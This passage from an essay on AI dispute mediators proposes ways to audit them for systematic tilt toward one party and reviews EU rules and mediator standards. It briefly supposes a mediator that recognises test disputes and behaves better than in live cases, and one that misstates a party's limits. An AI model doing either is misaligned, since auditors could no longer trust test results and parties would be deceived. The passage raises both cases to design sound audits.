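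Control over updates could let the retailer bias the mediator without intending to. Suppose the retailer tests two versions on refund disputes. Each settles 800 cases out of 1,000, but the average refund is $60 with the first version and $52 with the second. Choosing the second saves the retailer $6,400 per 1,000 disputes. The retailer may choose it only because it costs less, without instructing the mediator to favor the retailer. A customer sees only one version and can't know that the other would probably have led to a larger refund.

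A platform that supplies the mediator may have similar incentives, though they don't always favor the same side. A platform that takes a commission on sales may prefer a small discount to a full refund, while one that is short of buyers may prefer to keep them happy at a seller's expense. Dianping, the Chinese review site whose disputes Li and colleagues studied, hosts cases between consumers and merchants, and its parent company earns money from merchants. Users vote on the cases, which limits the platform's control. If an AI mediator replaced the voters, the platform could choose the model, write its instructions and decide when to change them.

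Large companies already control AI systems that negotiate with weaker parties. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) reports that Walmart uses an autonomous platform to negotiate contracts with its suppliers. The system represents Walmart, so suppliers have good reason not to reveal the worst terms they would accept. If a company presented a similar system as a neutral mediator, suppliers might tell it things they would never tell the company's buyers.

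A model's developer also has some control, especially if the same model represents both parties and mediates between them. *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* (Loupia, 2026) reports that Anthropic has been asking law firms how they defend a client without crushing the other side, before it launches agents that negotiate for users. Limits on how hard an agent pushes could protect weaker parties. But they would apply only to that developer's agents, so a party that could afford an unrestricted agent might gain from the limits on everyone else's.

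Parties can reduce these risks by choosing the mediator together, approving its instructions and keeping the same version until the case ends. Disclosing who pays for the mediator would also help, but a customer with one dispute can do little with this information except decline the mediation. Galanter thought that people who go to court once could gain by forming groups that act as repeat players. A tenants' association, for instance, could compare the results of hundreds of mediations and take its members' cases elsewhere if one mediator kept favoring landlords.

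## How to audit an AI mediator for tilt

An auditor can test whether an AI mediator favors one side by running the same dispute many times and changing one detail each time. This wouldn't work with a human mediator, who would remember the earlier runs. Comparing the outcomes of different disputes can't show whether the mediator is the reason one side does better. If a tenants' association compared hundreds of mediations and found that landlords were doing well, the landlords might have had stronger cases or better advisers.

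Tilt means a systematic shift of outcomes toward one side, measured against a stated benchmark. A court, a platform or a researcher could look for it in five steps:

1. The operator freezes one version of the mediator and declares the rule it uses to divide gains.
2. The auditor writes a set of disputes and decides what every term and each fallback is worth to the parties.
3. AI systems play the parties, and the auditor reruns each dispute with one detail changed.
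4. People play the parties in a smaller number of the same disputes.
5. After the launch, the auditor follows the results of real cases.

Researchers have used most of these methods separately, but apparently nobody has combined them to test an AI mediator. The full sequence is therefore a proposal.

| Part of the audit | Use so far |
|---|---|
| Measuring gains and distance from the frontier | Common in negotiation experiments, including some with AI agents |
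| Adding a status cue to one side's statement | Li and colleagues did this with human judges |
| Exchanging labels or the order of arguments | Studies of models that judge answers or legal disputes |
| Changing a party's fallback | Shah and colleagues did this with AI negotiators but no mediator |
| Scoring proposals against a declared rule | Singh and colleagues did this with the Nash solution |
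| Counting whom an AI mediator asks to concede | Proposed |
| Following tilt in live AI mediations | Proposed |

A researcher can run the invented disputes with only ordinary access to the mediator. Following real cases requires the operator's records. A platform already has these, and a court could demand them as a condition of using the system.

### Measuring the outcome

An audit should report how often the parties agree, how close their deals come to the Pareto frontier and how they divide the gains. In the two-issue example, Party 1 has a fallback of 160 points and Party 2, the weaker party, has 40. Four possible deals give these results:

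| Party 1 and Party 2 | Gains over fallback | Weaker party's share of the gains | Weaker party's gain, as a percentage of its best possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 and 200 | 40 and 160 | 80% | 89% |
| 220 and 160 | 60 and 120 | 67% | 67% |
| 240 and 120 | 80 and 80 | 50% | 44% |
| 190 and 100 | 30 and 60 | 67% | 33% |

The top three deals are the ones the largest-total, Nash and equal-gains rules select. None of the three shares is correct in itself, so the auditor needs the operator's declared rule as a benchmark. Suppose the mediator's deals give the weaker party an average of 60 percent. If the operator declared the Nash solution, the mediator tilts toward the stronger party by about 7 points. If it declared equal gains, the same deals tilt toward the weaker party by 10 points.

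In the last row, Party 1 gets 60 units of A and 70 units of B. The parties divide their gains in the same proportion as in the deal at 220 and 160, but each gains half as much. The mediator therefore scores 50 percent for efficiency and shows no tilt under the Nash rule. Measuring the distance to the frontier along a fixed division separates skill at finding trades from favoritism. Comparing total scores would mix the two, because the deal at 240 and 120 totals 360 out of a possible 400 and would look inefficient even though it lies on the frontier.

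The weaker party's share depends on the scale of the points. If Party 2 tripled all its points, its 80 percent share would become 92 percent with no change in the deal. An auditor can avoid this problem by also reporting each party's gain as a percentage of the most it could have gained, as in the last column.

Auditors can also measure a party's share of the gains only when the talks end in a deal. Suppose each of 100 disputes offers 100 points of joint gains. One version of a mediator settles 90 disputes and gets the weaker party 60 points in each. Another settles 60 and gets the weaker party 70 points in each. The second version gives the weaker party a larger share of each deal, but across all 100 disputes the weaker party averages 42 points with it and 54 with the first. Auditors should therefore report average gains with failed talks counted as zero, as well as the shares in completed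 deals.

### Measuring the conversation

An auditor can count how often the mediator asks each party to concede and calculate how many points that party would lose each time, because the terms of a deal reveal little about how the mediator influenced it. If Party 2 gives up ten units of B, for example, it loses 20 points and Party 1 gains only 10. The mediator doesn't necessarily need to ask both parties equally often, though. If Party 1 opens by demanding 279 points and the declared rule would give it 220, Party 1 should make most of the concessions.

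To measure the advantage of writing the first draft, the auditor can run the same mediation twice, starting once from each side's draft, and compare the final deals. In the two-issue example, Party 1 got 80 more points and Party 2 got 160 fewer when mediation started from Party 1's draft instead of an even split. Tessler and colleagues used embeddings to estimate a minority's influence on a group statement. An auditor could use them to check whose position the final text resembles, but not how many points each side got.

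The auditor can also count how often each side speaks first, how much it says and how often the mediator asks it for proof. As with concessions, equal numbers are not always the right target. These counts are most informative when the auditor compares two runs of the same dispute. If adding a professor's title to Party 1's messages makes the mediator ask Party 2 for more evidence, the title is influencing the mediator even if the deal stays the same.

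A language model could do most of the counting, but it might share the mediator's biases. The auditor should remove names and titles from the transcripts first, then have people check a sample.

### Changing a cue or changing a fallback

If the auditor changes only a status cue, the outcome should stay the same under any declared rule for dividing gains, because none of these rules uses such cues.

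An auditor could choose cues using the theory of social power that Li and colleagues used in their experiment on human judges. The theory identifies six sources of power: official position, the ability to reward, the ability to punish, expertise, the admiration of others and control of information. Some signs of power are more than status cues. An offer of compensation changes the deal, and a believable threat to sue may reveal a good fallback. A threat therefore belongs in this test only if the facts of the dispute make it empty.

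The other party may also react to the cue. If Party 2 sees that Party 1 is a professor and lowers its demands, the deal will change even if the mediator ignores the title. An auditor can isolate the mediator's response by stopping the conversation at the same message in both versions and comparing what the mediator proposes next. Running both versions to the end shows the cue's combined effect on the mediator and the parties.

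A change in a fallback is different because it may legitimately change the deal, but only by as much as the declared rule requires. When Party 1's fallback rises from 100 points to 160 and Party 2's stays at 40, the Nash solution moves from 200 points each to 220 for Party 1 and 160 for Party 2. If the operator has declared that rule but the mediator moves to 235 and 130, Party 1 gets 15 points more than the rule allows and Party 2 gets 30 fewer. The mediator is then giving Party 1's better fallback too much weight.

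For this test, the auditor should compare scores instead of shares. If the deal stays at 200 each, Party 2's share rises from 62 to 80 percent because Party 1 now has less to gain. That could look like a tilt toward Party 2 even though the mediator hasn't changed its proposal.

An operator who uses a general-purpose language model as a mediator may not know what rule the mediator follows. The auditor can still run the status-cue test, then try many different fallbacks and see which rule best fits the results. The auditor should also compare a fallback that a party can prove with one that it merely claims. If both change the deal equally, a party can gain by bluffing about its fallback.

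### Swapping roles

A role-swap test exchanges the parties' names, status or positions and checks whether the outcome follows the label. The auditor has to exchange one thing at a time. Suppose one party has a title and one gives its account first. These invented results come from running all four combinations:

| Who has the title | Who gives the first account | Party 2's share of the gains |
|---|---|---|
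| Party 1 | Party 1 | 58% |
| Party 1 | Party 2 | 62% |
| Party 2 | Party 1 | 64% |
| Party 2 | Party 2 | 68% |

Moving the title from Party 1 to Party 2 raises Party 2's average share from 60 to 66 percent. Letting Party 2 go first raises it from 61 to 65 percent. An auditor who tested only the conditions in the top and bottom rows would find a 10-point difference but couldn't tell how much of it came from the title and how much from going first.

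Some roles are hard to swap. Making the tenant the landlord also changes who owns the building and which laws apply, so a different outcome might be proper. A complete swap works better with two neighbors or two companies. In a dispute between a landlord and a tenant, the auditor can instead change the size of the landlord's business or the way the tenant writes.

Power can also be confounded with role, as in Wong's job negotiations, where the employer was always the stronger side. An auditor should give the better fallback to the employer in half the disputes and to the employee in the rest.

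### How many disputes to run

Language models often give different answers to the same input, so a single pair of runs proves little. Suppose an auditor wants to detect a cue that shifts the weaker party's share by 3 percentage points. The difference between the two runs of a dispute varies from one dispute to the next, with a standard deviation of 15 points. By the usual formula:

pairs needed = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 15² / 3² = 7.84 × 25 = 196

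Using 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 percent, and using 0.84 gives the test an 80 percent chance of detecting a real shift of this size (its power). The auditor therefore needs 196 disputes and 392 runs. Detecting a 1-point shift would take nine times as many. The standard deviation of 15 is an assumption, so the auditor should first run a small trial to estimate it.

Using the same disputes for both versions requires fewer runs. If the results of single runs also had a standard deviation of 15, and the results for the two versions of a dispute had a correlation of .5, comparing unrelated disputes would take 784 runs instead of 392. But the 196 pairs need to come from different disputes. Running one quarrel about a water leak 196 times would precisely measure the mediator's behavior in that quarrel but give almost no information about other cases.

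Testing many cues increases the risk of a false alarm. With ten independent tests, an unbiased mediator would have about a 40 percent chance of failing at least one. Lowering the threshold for each test from .05 to .005 reduces that chance to about 5 percent but raises the number of pairs needed per cue to about 333.

A mediator may still favor one party even if the audit finds no statistically significant shift. After 196 pairs, the margin of error is about 2.1 points either way. If the measured shift is 0.5 points toward the stronger party, the true shift could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 points toward the weaker party to 2.6 toward the stronger one. An auditor who had decided in advance to tolerate up to 3 points could pass the mediator. If the measured shift were 1.5 points, the range would extend to 3.6, so the mediator shouldn't pass, even though the shift isn't statistically significant.

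An average can also hide biases that cancel out. A mediator might favor people with titles in disputes about money and disadvantage them in disputes between neighbors. Auditors should decide beforehand which types of dispute to report separately, and run enough tests of each type to detect a bias.

### How an audit can go wrong

Simulated parties may not behave like people. Most of the small models that Shah and colleagues tested used a strong bargaining position poorly. With such parties, a mediator could look evenhanded only because the stronger one never pressed its advantage. The auditor can check by having people play a sample of the disputes for real money. If one version of the mediator gives weak parties better results than another in simulation but worse results with people, the simulation can't be relied on to choose between them.

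In real disputes, nobody knows how many points each outcome is worth to each party. Asking the parties afterwards helps, but their priorities may have changed, as sellers' priorities did in Hale and Gratch's jersey trial. Errors about fallbacks can be just as serious. If Party 2 accepts a deal worth 120 points and the auditor thinks its fallback was worth 40, Party 2 appears to have received half the gains. If the fallback was actually worth 80, Party 2 received only a third. An auditor should calculate the share under several plausible fallbacks and report the range.

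Money is easier to observe, but an auditor who compares settlements must still adjust for differences between the cases, as LaFree and Rack did. A platform can avoid much of this difficulty by randomly assigning real disputes to two versions of its mediator. Suppose refunds again average $60 with one version and $52 with the other, with a standard deviation of $40. By the same kind of calculation, about 392 cases with each version would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Customers would probably not notice it, just as people with a weaker AI representative did not notice their losses. However, this comparison would show only that one version was worse for customers than the other, and both could still tilt toward the retailer.

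Some of the most important cases may never produce a deal, so the auditor should follow every case from the moment someone opens it and record who left and at what point. A table of settlements would omit a customer who gave up after the mediator's third request for a receipt. The auditor can't count the trades that nobody proposed in real cases, but a program can list them for an invented dispute.

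The mediator might recognize an invented dispute as a test and behave more carefully than usual. To reduce this risk, the auditor can base test disputes on real ones, changing the details but leaving in the spelling mistakes. Another model can then try to tell the test conversations from real ones. If it succeeds much more than half the time, the mediator may be able to as well. The auditor should also compare the mediator's conduct in tests and in similar live cases. If it asks weaker parties for 50 percent of the concessions in tests but 65 percent in live cases, the test results are unreliable.

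Finally, the operator may change the mediator after it passes the audit. A new sentence in the instructions could matter as much as a new underlying model. The auditor can require the operator to record every change and rerun a standard set of disputes before each release. Some disputes should stay secret, because an operator who knew them all could adjust the mediator until it passed. The record should include versions the operator tested and rejected, so the auditor can see whether, for example, a retailer keeps choosing the version with the lowest refunds.

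### Confidentiality and inspection

The best evidence of tilt is often what parties tell the mediator in private. For example, an auditor can't judge whether Party 2 got a fair share without knowing its fallback if the talks fail. But if parties expect outsiders to read their private messages, they may stop being candid.

Under the 2005 standards of the American Bar Association, American Arbitration Association and Association for Conflict Resolution, a mediator may not pass on anything from a private session without the consent of the person who disclosed it. Mediators should not tell outsiders how the parties behaved, though they may report, if required, whether the parties attended and whether they settled. A mediator who takes part in research or evaluation should protect the parties' anonymity and respect their reasonable expectations of confidentiality. The standards therefore allow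 audits, but a mediator cannot simply give the auditor the transcripts.

AI adds another risk because the company that supplies the model may keep what people type. Kim warns in *What privacy leads must ask before allowing generative AI* (December 2026) that parties who put settlement proposals or unredacted records into unvetted AI tools may expose trade secrets or accidentally waive attorney-client privilege. An auditor who uploads transcripts to a second model could create the same risks.

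Invented disputes avoid most of this conflict because they contain nobody's secrets. The status-cue, fallback and role-swap tests can all use them, so only monitoring requires real cases. The operator could run the auditor's monitoring program on its own computers and release only totals, not transcripts. The auditor would have to verify that the operator used the right program and included every case.

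Aggregate results can reveal the amount of a single confidential settlement. Suppose an operator reports an average settlement of $50,000 for a company's first ten cases, then $55,000 for the first eleven. Anyone can calculate that the eleventh case settled for $105,000. The operator should therefore publish results only for large groups of cases and not update them after each new case.

If an auditor needs to read conversations, the mediator can ask for the parties' consent before the talks begin. Relying on consent biases the sample if, for example, large companies refuse more often than their customers. The auditor can measure part of this bias by comparing settlement rates between those who consented and those who did not. A court could also appoint an auditor who is bound by the same duty of confidentiality as the mediator. Deleting every transcript immediately would protect privacy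 best but make later complaints almost impossible to investigate. A reasonable compromise is to keep encrypted records for a limited time and give the key to someone other than the operator.

### European rules

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets stricter requirements for AI systems it classifies as high-risk. These include systems that help courts research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to a case, as well as systems used "in a similar way in alternative dispute resolution", which covers mediation, arbitration and other ways of settling disputes out of court.

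Many AI mediators will probably fall outside the high-risk category. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for comment in May, include a system only if the procedure's outcome has legal effects for the parties. An outcome that binds only one side, such as the trader in a consumer dispute, is enough. The guidelines exclude procedures that end in a voluntary agreement or a nonbinding recommendation. But parties can sometimes ask a court to give a mediated agreement the same effect as a judgment, so the Commission says that whether a system is included depends on national law and the facts of each case.

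The system must also help with legal or factual analysis. A mediator that predicts what a court would award would probably qualify, but one that only compares the parties' priorities might not. The draft is inconsistent about whether a system used in dispute resolution must help both to interpret the facts and law and to apply the law, or whether one of these is enough. Adding a human supervisor would not by itself take a system out of the category.

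Excluding voluntary agreements makes some sense because a party can refuse one, but a biased mediator does its harm by getting a party to accept a worse deal. If Party 2 signs the deal at 279 and 42 because the mediator never mentioned a better one, the agreement is voluntary and the strictest rules may not cover the mediator.

Those rules also do not apply to this category until December 2, 2027, under an amendment the European Union made to the Act in July 2026. Systems already on the market by then are covered only if their design later changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, in any case. An older private mediator that switches to a new underlying model may therefore have to comply, depending on whether the switch counts as a significant change.

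Once the rules apply, they will help auditors by requiring providers to keep monitoring high-risk systems after release. According to the law firm Steptoe, the Commission must publish guidance on this monitoring, with a template, by September 2, 2027. The European Union's amendments also let public bodies that enforce fundamental rights obtain documentation through the authorities that supervise the market. A body that handles discrimination complaints could use this power to look for evidence that a mediator treats speakers of a dialect differently.

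Separate rules for consumer disputes do cover procedures that end in a voluntary agreement. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2025/2647* (2025) applies to approved bodies that settle disputes between consumers and traders. When such a body uses automated means in its decision-making, it must tell the parties in advance and let them ask a qualified person to review the outcome. Under the directive, decision-making includes actions that influence the outcome, so an AI mediator that proposes terms may well be covered. National authorities must also check how these bodies operate. Member states must apply the new rules from September 20, 2028.

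Human review can catch a bad settlement but is poorly suited to finding tilt. A reviewer who sees a customer accept a $52 refund cannot know that similar customers would have received $60 with another version of the mediator. The authorities could find this out by asking for results across many cases. The bodies' activity reports, due at least every two years, would be a natural place to publish those results.

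### Professional standards

American mediators work mainly under professional codes. The Model Standards require mediators to withdraw if they can't be impartial, and to avoid the appearance of partiality. Under the same standards, a mediator should not accept a fee that depends on the result or the size of the settlement. A company that charged for its AI mediator only when the parties settled would conflict with this rule, and would have a reason to push reluctant parties toward a deal.

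Mediators also have a professional duty to be honest. The New York State Bar Association's *Lawyer-Mediators and ABA Opinion 518* explains that a mediator may not exaggerate the way a lawyer may when negotiating for a client, because parties rely more heavily on a mediator's statements knowing the mediator is neutral. An auditor can test an AI mediator's honesty in an invented dispute, where the parties' true limits are known. If Party 1 has privately said that it would accept 200 points, the mediator should not tell Party 2 that Party 1 will never go below 240.

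Guidance written specifically for AI is more general. UMass Amherst (2026) describes advice from two dispute-resolution organizations that calls for human oversight, disclosure and a check for bias before a mediator adopts a tool. The advice expands on the organizations' earlier standards for online dispute resolution, which the International Organization for Standardization adopted in 2025. The American Arbitration Association tells organizations that administer disputes to assess their AI suppliers continuously. An audit could turn such advice into a test that an operator can pass or fail, but someone must still choose what to measure and what limits to set.

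Enforcement is weak in many places. The Model Standards have the force of law only if a court or regulator adopts them. *Mediation Standards of Conduct*, a May 2026 column from the American Arbitration Association, reports that a joint committee is reassessing the Model Standards and that such codes may lack "any teeth".

The column also gives the example of a mediator who protects a less powerful party and so may breach the duty to appear impartial. Yet under the Model Standards, mediators should look for ways to help a party who has trouble understanding the process or the options. An audit that only compared the attention each side received might penalize an AI mediator for explaining a contract twice to a confused tenant. An auditor can distinguish help from favoritism with a role-swap test, making the landlord the confused party and checking whether the mediator explains the contract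 twice to the landlord too.
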